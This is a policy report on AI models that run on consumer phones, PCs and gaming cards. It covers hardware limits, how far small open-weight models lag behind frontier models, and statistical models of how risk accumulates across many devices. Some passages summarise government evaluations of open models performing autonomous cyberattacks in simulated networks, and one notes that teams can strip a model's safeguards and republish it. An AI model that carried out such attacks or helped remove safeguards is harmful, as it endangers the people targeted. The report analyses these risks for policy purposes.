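# Societal risk from millions of AI-capable consumer devices, and what governments can do about it

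## AI-capable consumer devices and what they can run

An AI-capable consumer device is a phone, computer, console, home robot or similar product sold to the public that can run a generative AI model on its own chips. Generative models write text and computer code, hold conversations and make images. Most people use them over the internet, where a phone sends a question to a company's data centre and displays the answer. With on-device AI, also known as local AI, the model runs on the user's own hardware and the question can stay there. People already own hundreds of millions of devices that can do this to some degree, but most AI policy deals with large data centres and the few companies that run them. Whether this focus is a problem depends first on what consumer devices can run.

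### Weights, training and inference

Nearly all current AI models are artificial neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. During training, a program processes a vast amount of text or images and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the finished model on a new question, with the weights fixed. A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

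Both stages use computing power, or compute. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and often express hardware capacity in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimated that training an advanced model typically involved tens of thousands of specialised chips, while running one copy took perhaps a few dozen. Inference still accounts for most of the world's AI computing, but only because so many people use the models at once.

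A trained model's weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. Anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training, and copying it costs almost nothing. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.

### Why memory decides what fits

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the device's fast working memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), so a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes (GB). That is twice the 32 GB on NVIDIA's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090.

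Quantisation avoids this problem by rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. The memory needed in gigabytes equals the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits per weight the same model needs 32 × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 GB, so it fits on the card with memory left over.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that inference takes around 20% more memory than the weights alone, which brings the example to about 19 GB. Long inputs add more, because the program keeps intermediate results for every word it has read. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, they calculated 810 GB for the weights at 16 bits and 405 GB at 8 bits, plus another 123 GB to handle the longest text the model accepts. Even at 4 bits, the weights would take over 200 GB, far more memory than any gaming card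 has.

Rounding also reduces quality somewhat, by an amount that depends on the task and the method. A developer can instead train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model far too big for a home computer. Its distilled version, with 8 billion parameters, runs on one. Models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters are often small enough for consumer hardware and are called low-compute models. The 32-billion example is slightly above that threshold.

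### Why bandwidth decides how fast it runs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each new token the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory. Memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Video Card Specifications*. With the 16 GB model, it can therefore produce at most 1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second, many times faster than anyone reads. Each weight takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model needs about 64 billion operations per token. NVIDIA rates the card at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, the card could produce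 about 52,000 tokens per second, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

Phones have much less memory bandwidth. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 Mobile Platform*, a chip for expensive Android phones, supports memory running at up to 4.8 GHz. Assuming a 64-bit connection to that memory, which is common in such phones, the chip can read about 77 GB per second. The 16 GB model could then produce at most five tokens per second, roughly reading pace, but few phones have enough memory to hold it. A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 2 GB and could produce up to 38 tokens per second.

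The same calculation can be used to check advertised speeds. Futurum Group's *Is Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 the Benchmark for Next-Gen Flagship Phones?* repeats a figure of up to 220 tokens per second for a related Qualcomm chip, without giving the model size. With memory bandwidth of about 77 GB per second, a chip running at that speed can read only 0.35 GB per token, which is the size of a model with about 700 million parameters stored at 4 bits each.

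Two techniques can raise the ceiling that memory bandwidth sets on generation speed. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass over its weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Android Authority reported in 2026 that Qualcomm's next phone processor will run mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion parameters. If such a model used 3 billion parameters per token (a figure chosen for illustration), then at 4 bits per weight the chip would read 1.5 GB for each token, and the ceiling would rise to about 50 tokens per second. The whole model would still have to fit in memory, where it would take up 15 GB.

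### The devices, and what each count includes

Phones are by far the largest class. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts "GenAI-capable" phones at 36% of shipments in 2025 and forecasts 45% of 1.08 billion in 2026. That is roughly 450 million phones in 2025 and 490 million in 2026. The firm's earlier *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) projected that cumulative shipments would pass one billion by the third quarter of 2026. Most of those phones are probably still in use, since the first appeared in late 2023 and owners now keep a phone for nearly four years (TelecomLead, *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*).

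The figures are based on a loose definition of "GenAI-capable", because neither release sets a minimum for memory or speed. The 2025 release links the full set of features to more memory and a neural processing unit (NPU) suited to language models. An NPU is a part of the chip that specialises in AI arithmetic. In practice, the label goes with a higher price, because the extra memory for model weights keeps these phones above $400 wholesale. Counterpoint Research also sees a clear gap between owning one of these phones and regularly using its AI.

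The share of personal computers that count as AI-capable can vary more than twentyfold depending on the definition. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, forecast 77.8 million "AI PCs" for 2025, or 31% of all PCs, and 143 million for 2026. Heise online's *Market researchers* explains that Gartner counts any PC with an NPU as an AI PC. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* reports that AI PCs made up 42.5% of shipments in the third quarter of 2025, according to Omdia, another research firm. It also reports that machines meeting Microsoft's stricter Copilot+ standard, which requires 16 GB of memory and an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations per second (40 TOPS), made up 1.9% of the market in the first quarter of that year. An Omdia analyst cited in the article believes most buyers get an NPU only because the PC they picked contains one. Gartner's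 forecast for 2026 now looks too high, since it dates from August 2025 and IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

None of these definitions quite measures how well a device can run language models. Memory capacity and bandwidth determine which model it can run and how quickly the model generates text. NPU speed matters when the device processes a long prompt, because the chip handles many tokens per pass. By Gartner's definition, a thin office laptop with an NPU is an AI PC, but a desktop with a large gaming graphics card and no NPU is not, even though the desktop can run a much bigger model.

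Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) reports shipments of 44.8 million gaming cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The firm blames the quarterly fall on memory prices, which AI demand has driven up. The count includes every add-in card, regardless of memory, but excludes the graphics chips in gaming laptops.

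The best guide to graphics memory is the voluntary hardware survey on Steam, Valve's PC games shop. TechRadar reported that in July 2026, 36% of surveyed users had at least 16 GB and 47% had 8 GB or less. Less than a year earlier, 6.8% had cards with exactly 16 GB. Some of that jump may be an artefact, because Valve has since corrected a fault that misreported the memory of some cards, according to release notes found by PC Gamer. The 32 GB card from the worked example was in only 0.36% of surveyed machines in November 2025, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*. A more typical good card has 16 GB, enough for about 24 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

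Three smaller classes of device matter more for what they can do than for their numbers, and the counts above omit them or do not list them separately. Large-memory desktops let the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. With 128 GB, such a machine can hold the 32-billion-parameter model at its full 16 bits, or one of about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, although it usually runs a model more slowly than a gaming card that can also hold it. Consoles contain graphics chips much like those of a gaming PC, but they normally run only software the manufacturer has approved. Home robots are still a small market. Deloitte, the consultancy, estimates the whole market for AI chips in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles at under $5 billion in 2026 and expects any boom in robots to come after 2030.

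These figures all measure capacity. Deloitte also predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026 would happen in data centres or on companies' own servers, since the NPUs in phones and PCs suit only brief jobs such as summarising an email.

### Built-in models and models the owner installs

One way on-device AI reaches people is through the phone's operating system, which leaves the phone maker in control. Apple and Samsung both have their own on-device models, and Chinese brands use Chinese models in their home market. The maker picks the model, decides what it may do and can replace it through a software update. Updates had brought limited AI features to over 250 million older phones by October 2025, according to Counterpoint Research, and they can also correct or remove a feature. Some features on "AI phones" and AI PCs run in the cloud instead. Microsoft's newer voice and screen-reading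 features for Windows do, according to Engadget, and they work on PCs with no NPU.

The owner can instead download an open-weight model and run it with a program such as LM Studio or Ollama, both of which NVIDIA promotes to buyers of its gaming cards. The model then works without an internet connection or a company controlling access to it. Solaiman and colleagues list the benefits to the owner as privacy, a version that never changes unexpectedly and complete freedom to fine-tune. They also describe locally hosted models as "less monitorable or not monitorable", which makes misuse hard to detect, and note that a malicious user can adapt one unobserved. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already hold.

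### Why policy has looked to data centres

Governments can try to control AI by regulating data, algorithms, skilled people, finished models or hardware. Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for hardware, arguing that AI compute has four properties that the others mostly lack. Export controls on advanced chips and legal duties that apply above a compute threshold both draw on this reasoning. But by "AI chips" they meant only high-end data-centre chips, and the case for regulating gaming cards or phones looks quite different.

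The first property is detectability, which large data centres have and consumer devices lack. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in an industrial building that needs permits, cooling and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, less than a small electric heater, and no one outside the house can see whether it is running a language model or a video game.

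Hardware is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. The owner of a data centre can refuse a customer or cut off an intruder. A government can in principle stop a consumer chip from going on sale, but after the sale the power to exclude passes to the buyer, who is the person a rule would target. The only other control is what the manufacturer keeps through software, which is considerable on a console and slight on a PC.

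Consumer hardware does better on quantifiability, because specification sheets list its memory and speed and market researchers count shipments every quarter. But these figures don't show how many of the devices run AI, or which models they run.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, largely holds for consumer devices. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. TSMC also makes the RTX 5090's processor, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. Three companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, supply the processors for the graphics cards that Jon Peddie Research counts. Governments could therefore still apply a rule at the factory or the design firm, but it would also affect every gamer and phone buyer.

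Sastry and colleagues anticipated most of this and deliberately advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone, largely to protect privacy. They conceded that individual copies of a model are extremely difficult to find once the weights are circulating, so they favoured regulating earlier, while the model is still in training and its developer still needs a data centre. They expected phone chips to be unsuited to training or running the most powerful models. They also recognised that their approach could weaken if better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with less compute, or if narrow models proved dangerous despite needing little compute. Exempting consumer devices is safe only as long as the models that fit on them cannot do serious damage, which depends on how far those models lag behind the most advanced ones.

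## How soon frontier abilities reach consumer hardware

The capability lag is how long a model that fits on a consumer device takes to match an ability level that the best models, known as frontier models, have already reached. The capability gap is how much less able the consumer model is than frontier models at a given time. The gap depends on both the lag and how fast frontier models are improving, though people often treat the lag and the gap as one number. If the lag stays the same and frontier models start improving faster, the gap widens.

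Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures that speed with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. A device that is always nine months behind the frontier would trail by 4.5 points at the slower rate and by 10.5 at the faster one.

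The lag matters most when a fixed level of skill is dangerous. If a model needs a certain ability to help someone break into a hospital's network, the lag is the time defenders have before that ability reaches home computers. When both sides use AI, the gap in ability between their models matters more, because a defender with the best model may be able to stay ahead of an attacker with a weaker one.

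### One gaming card against the frontier in 2025

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, with open-weight models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500. The best of these open models matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch used four measures. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages several tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. On LMArena, people choose the better of two unnamed models' answers, and their votes produce chess-style ratings.

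The small models had between 4 and 33 billion parameters. Epoch's data make it possible to work out the lag and the gap on each measure in July 2025:

| Measure | Best small model | First closed model to score as high | Lag | Best closed model in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 74 | o1 (December 2024): 75 | 7 months | Grok 4: 87 |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 82 | o1 (December 2024): 84 | 7 months | Grok 4: 87 |
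| Intelligence Index | Qwen3 30B-A3B: 53 | o3-mini (January 2025): 55 | 6 months | Grok 4: 68 |
| LMArena | Qwen3 30B-A3B: 1,382 | o1 (December 2024): 1,398 | 8 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1,458 |

All four lags are near the short end of Epoch's range, but the small models were still well behind the best closed ones on most measures.

Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* provides some evidence for this among open models of all sizes. It compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If small models also fall four months further behind on private tests, Epoch's range becomes 10 to 16 months.

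### The lag in late 2026

By April 2026, small open-weights models had matched the low and medium reasoning settings of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives Google's Gemma 4 31B a score of 39, equal to GPT-5 on low, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, equal to GPT-5 on medium. Both can run on a MacBook after quantisation. Gemma 4 came out that month, about eight months after GPT-5. The lag is longer if another closed model reached 39 before GPT-5 did.

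Four months later Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which is no larger than its predecessor. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from July (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). In early June only two companies had a model that scored above 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

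The lag is about five months, not the one month that the tie with Luna suggests, because other closed models had reached that level earlier. GPT-5.4, released in March, was the first to reach 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The lag may be slightly longer than five months because a revision of the index in August raised scores a little. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 that month, so the gap was 11 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

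These totals hide large differences between abilities, which is why Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap with a single number. Factual knowledge is the clearest weakness of small models. On a test of factual recall and avoiding made-up answers, Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.5 27B at −42, a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 at −30, and GPT-5 at −10. More reasoning doesn't help much here, because a model with fewer weights can store fewer facts.

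The newest small models are better still, but it is harder to tell how many months behind the frontier they are. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of small open-weight models, places Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini joint first, ahead of Qwen 3.8 27B, but doesn't compare them with closed models. Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per weight it takes up 13 GB and fits on a 16 GB gaming card.

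A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that models running on consumer hardware lag frontier models by five to eight months on general benchmarks. The lag is probably longer on private tests, and certainly longer for factual knowledge.

### Open-weight models on cyber tasks

Most published estimates of the lag cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A four-month lag can coincide with a gap this large partly because the frontier moves in jumps. An open model may match a four-month-old closed model just as a much stronger closed model appears.

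The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has separately estimated the lag for cyberattack abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February at every level of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2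 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the test used few networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

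The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but its full assessment rated the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In April 2026, after Opus 4.6 came out, closed models made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. It is uncertain whether open models can repeat that jump as quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch used different tests, so the estimate doesn't prove that the lag has grown again, but it shows no sign of further narrowing.

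None of these models fits on an ordinary consumer device. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, as Willison notes, so even at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 377 GB, enough to fill twelve RTX 5090 cards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model AISI tested, has 1.7 trillion parameters in its August version and needs more than twice as much memory. A company or a criminal group could rent servers to run them, but a home computer can't match their abilities until a small model does, which adds to the lag. On the general index this took about two months, since Qwen 3.8 27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 in August. If small models gain cyber skills equally fast, those skills would reach a gaming card six to nine months after the frontier. They may well take longer, because the general index doesn't measure the ability to carry out long attacks.

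### How many ordinary questions a local model can answer

Many everyday requests don't need a frontier model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these requests local models could handle. They ran 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and about 38,000 exam questions on more than 20 open-weight models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. They checked the models' answers to the reasoning and exam questions against reference answers. For the chat prompts, an AI judge decided whether the local model's answer was at least as good as Qwen3-235B's, a much larger open-weight model.

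The study reports that local models correctly answered 88.7% of the questions. This headline figure overstates the models' performance because it counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, as if the user always knew which one to ask. On an exam with ten options per question, 20 independent random guesses would include the right answer 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% of the questions. Its 120 billion parameters take up about 60 GB at 4 bits, so it needs a large-memory desktop. Qwen3-14B, which fits on a 16 GB card, answered about 60%. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits answered 38% of a smaller sample and took 37 seconds per question. On most consumer devices, performance is closer to the last two results than to 71.3%.

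Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that the best local model of 2023 answered 23.2% of the questions, while 2024's answered 48.7% and 2025's answered 71.3%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. This split slightly understates the hardware's role, because the 2025 model would not have fitted in the 24 GB of memory on the card they used for 2023.

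All of these questions take a single reply, and none test long conversations, long documents or agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps). Errors build up in such work. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of 245 agent tasks. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools, Qwen3-30B succeeded 6.4% of the time on an Apple desktop. A larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, was nearly as accurate on the same desktop as on a server with eight H100 chips, completing 37.5% of a set of command-line tasks compared with 39.7% on the server, but it took eleven times as long.

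### Why small models catch up

The process usually starts with distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers, often with the reasoning written out. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released a version of the same size, trained on the output of its large R1 model, and it scored 62 in Epoch AI's data. By May 2025 a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen 3.8 27B as a distilled descendant of Alibaba's largest model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Distillation shortens the lag but cannot remove it, because someone has to build the large model first.

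Developers also train small models on far more data. The Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, describe how to divide a fixed training budget between a model's size and its data to get the best result. They ignore the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more data than the laws recommend. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has more than tripled every year since 2022, and that by 2025 recent models used about 20 times the recommended amount.

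Quantisation then shrinks the finished model to fit on a consumer device. VentureBeat described the 4-bit versions of Qwen3.5 as nearly lossless, but small models on phones can lose more accuracy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues cut a 4-billion-parameter model on the iPhone from 16 bits to 4, its accuracy fell from 42.5% to 38%, while the time per answer dropped from 93 seconds to 37.

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5 35B A3B has 256 groups of weights, called experts, in each expert layer. It uses eight of them per token, plus one that is always active, so only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are in use. It scored 37 on the Intelligence Index, five points below the 27-billion-parameter version that uses every weight, but the chip reads only a ninth as much per token.

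Faster chips and larger memories come last, and people get them only when they buy a new device. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the memory of top consumer hardware grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. Better models, by contrast, run on hardware people already own. Someone who bought a 16 GB graphics card in 2024 can download a much more capable model today for free, so the millions of devices already sold keep gaining abilities.

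### What could lengthen the lag

Recent progress may not carry over to long agent tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20 on the company's newer, harder index, which is made up largely of such tasks. That score isn't comparable with the earlier 52, but it is well above the median of 11 for similar models. The time the model needs is a stronger reason for doubt. On a server that produces 64 tokens per second, it takes 28.8 minutes per task, which works out to about 110,000 tokens. An Apple M4 Max computer reads 546 GB per second from memory and could produce at most 40 tokens per second with a 4-bit version of the model, so the same task would take at least 46 minutes.

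But small models aren't weak at every kind of agent work. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate index of agent tasks, ahead of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which scored 46. The lag for agents may vary more from task to task.

Data centres have a much clearer advantage when running many copies at once. Through a technique called batching, a chip that serves 64 users together can read the weights once and use them for all 64 replies. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that this cut the energy per question by a factor of 12 to 20 on an Nvidia B200 data-centre chip. A person asking one question at a time gets no such saving. Someone running several agents on a gaming card can also batch their work, but each agent needs memory for its own intermediate results, and the card has little spare memory. A home computer may therefore match the quality of last year's best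 model but do far less work than a company can get from that model.

High memory prices could limit improvements in consumer devices. They have already depressed sales of gaming cards, according to Jon Peddie Research, and a long shortage would leave most owners with 16 GB of memory or less. This would slow the spread of larger models, but small models have improved a great deal without growing much. The largest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 10 on the Intelligence Index. Its 31-billion-parameter successor scored 32 a year later, with reasoning switched off in both cases.

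The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Alibaba already withholds the weights of some models, and the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max lacks some abilities of the version Alibaba hosts. Governments could also restrict releases. No single company could stop the supply, since at least eight developers have models in Artificial Analysis's ranking of small models. If every developer stopped publishing weights, people could still fine-tune the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by up to a month each month.

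## What it means for risk to add up across devices

Cumulative risk is the total expected harm from a very large number of devices and users, each of which may add very little. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose each of 100 million devices has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is then $1 a year per device, or $100 million a year in total.

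The total risk across devices can arise in four ways. Many small harms can add up, a rare user can do great harm, one flaw can affect every device at once, or someone can pool many devices into one large computer. These call for different responses, but a government that knows only the total can't tell which it faces.

Small harms are the simplest case. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, expect accidents such as bad health advice to increase with the number of users. Suppose 100 million people each ask a local model one medical question a year, and one answer in 100,000 leads someone to put off treatment. Then 1,000 people a year would put off treatment. The harm is proportional to both the number of users and the error rate.

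When the risk comes from rare users, a handful of people may cause nearly all the damage, so making everyone else slightly more careful would achieve little.

In a correlated failure, many devices fail at once because they share a model, program or supplier. The number of devices then affects the size of disasters more than their frequency.

Pooled devices can be dangerous even if each one works properly and is harmless by itself. Suppose a task needs the computing power of 1,000 data-centre chips, and ten gaming cards linked over the internet do the work of one chip. The task then needs a pool of 10,000 cards, and 9,000 would be too few. Whether real pools can work this well depends largely on how fast their devices can exchange data.

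### Rare users among very many devices

Let N be the number of devices and p the chance that someone uses a given device for serious misuse within a year. The expected number of cases is N × p. If the cases are independent, so that misuse of one device makes misuse of another no more or less likely, the chance that every device escapes misuse is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one case is therefore

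1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 million devices and an illustrative p of one in 100 million, this gives one expected case a year and a 63% chance of at least one. The chance isn't 100% because the cases don't space themselves out evenly. About 37% of years have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. With the same p, other numbers of devices give these results:

| Devices | Expected cases a year | Chance of at least one |
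|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of devices from 10 million to 100 million makes at least one case much more likely. Increasing it from 300 million to 1 billion barely changes that chance, but it more than triples the expected number of cases.

Nobody has measured p, and doing so would be very hard. If p were three in 100 million a year, 100 million devices would still produce no cases in about 5% of years. One year without cases therefore can't rule out an average of three a year. Studying a sample of users wouldn't help either, because at that rate a year-long trial with 10,000 people would produce an average of 0.0003 cases.

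Some cases would also go unrecorded, since local models are hard to monitor. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, even though Z.ai, which developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, has a commercial interest in open releases.

### When devices fail together

Now suppose, again for illustration, that each device has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a serious failure, such as an intruder taking control of it. With 100 million devices, the average is 10,000 failures a year. If the failures are independent, their standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly total typically varies, is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 100. The total would then be between 9,700 and 10,300 in nearly every year.

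If all 100 million devices instead share a single flaw, an attacker who exploits it would make them all fail together. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 each year, almost every year passes without a failure. The average is still 10,000 failures a year, but the standard deviation is now about one million.

Authorities can plan for 10,000 separate failures a year. Insurers, repair services and the police would see such cases every week and learn how much capacity they need. They would get no such practice with the shared flaw, because there is a 99.9% chance that ten years of records would contain no failures. Anyone relying on past incidents would then conclude that the devices were safe. It would help more to look for the flaw in advance, set up a fast way to update devices, and make sure essential services can run without them.

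Most real cases fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two devices, the variance of the yearly total (the square of its standard deviation) is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose ρ, the correlation between any two devices' failures, is only 0.0001. Learning that one device has failed then raises the chance that another has failed from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Across 100 million devices, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from 100, if failures were independent, to 10,000, which is as large as the average. A correlation too weak to notice between two devices can therefore account for most of the variation in the total. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI on consumer devices.

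Using a variety of models usually limits how many devices fail at once. Suppose ten unrelated models each run on 10 million devices, and each model has its own one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous flaw. Compared with running one such model on all 100 million devices, disasters happen about ten times as often but usually affect a tenth as many devices. This is better if harm grows faster than the number of devices that fail, as it does when repair services run out of capacity.

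Open-weight models could increase or reduce this variety. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that these models may make failures less correlated, because developers can customise them into versions that behave differently. Tse and colleagues point out that many products can descend from a few base models and inherit their flaws. Customising a model doesn't necessarily remove an inherited weakness, so the number of differently named models probably overstates the real variety.

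### Do more devices mean more misuse?

The formula for rare users makes the answer look obvious, but only because it treats p as fixed. The argument that more devices mean more misuse actually rests on five claims:

1. The number of devices that can run capable models is growing.
2. Those models can help someone do serious harm.
3. More devices mean more people who are both willing and able to do it.
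4. Those people couldn't do the same harm by other means.
5. Defences don't improve enough to cancel the increase.

Judging by sales figures, the number of capable devices is almost certainly growing. But N should include only devices that can run a model good enough for the harm in question. N is already very large for fake nudes, because by early 2024 many image models that people could use to make them ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, according to Kapoor and colleagues. N is probably still small for long attacks on computer networks, because the open-weight models that AISI tested need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. N can also rise suddenly when a new small model is released, because the model can run on devices people already own.

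The number of malicious people, rather than the number of devices, may limit the risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a particular attack, and 900 of them already own a suitable computer. Doubling the number of such computers can add at most 100 attackers, an increase of 11%. Here p falls as N grows, because most of the new devices go to people who don't want to harm anyone. A second device also adds little for someone who already has one, unless the attack needs a lot of computing power.

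More devices add the most risk if only a lack of access or skill was stopping people from misusing AI. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that as small models become cheaper to train, run and adapt, dangerous abilities will reach more people, including some who would misuse them. Kembery acknowledges that small models may eventually stop improving, but so far they have not.

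Tse and colleagues explain why most of these people wouldn't need much skill. They divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI company's. Removing a model's safeguards thoroughly may take a professional team, but a single team can then remove much of the skill barrier for all ordinary users by publishing the modified version for everyone to download.

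Downloading a model doesn't give someone a motive, or the money, materials and accomplices that many crimes require. Where those are scarce, extra devices add little risk. The risk depends more on how many people want to do serious harm and lack only a capable model than on the number of devices, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

### What local AI adds to existing dangers

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The analyst identifies a specific threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of this harm already exists and how well current defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and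 assumptions.

Of seven published studies of misuse assessed with this method, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, six were incomplete. Those six had not on their own demonstrated an increase in risk, though this doesn't mean the dangers were small.

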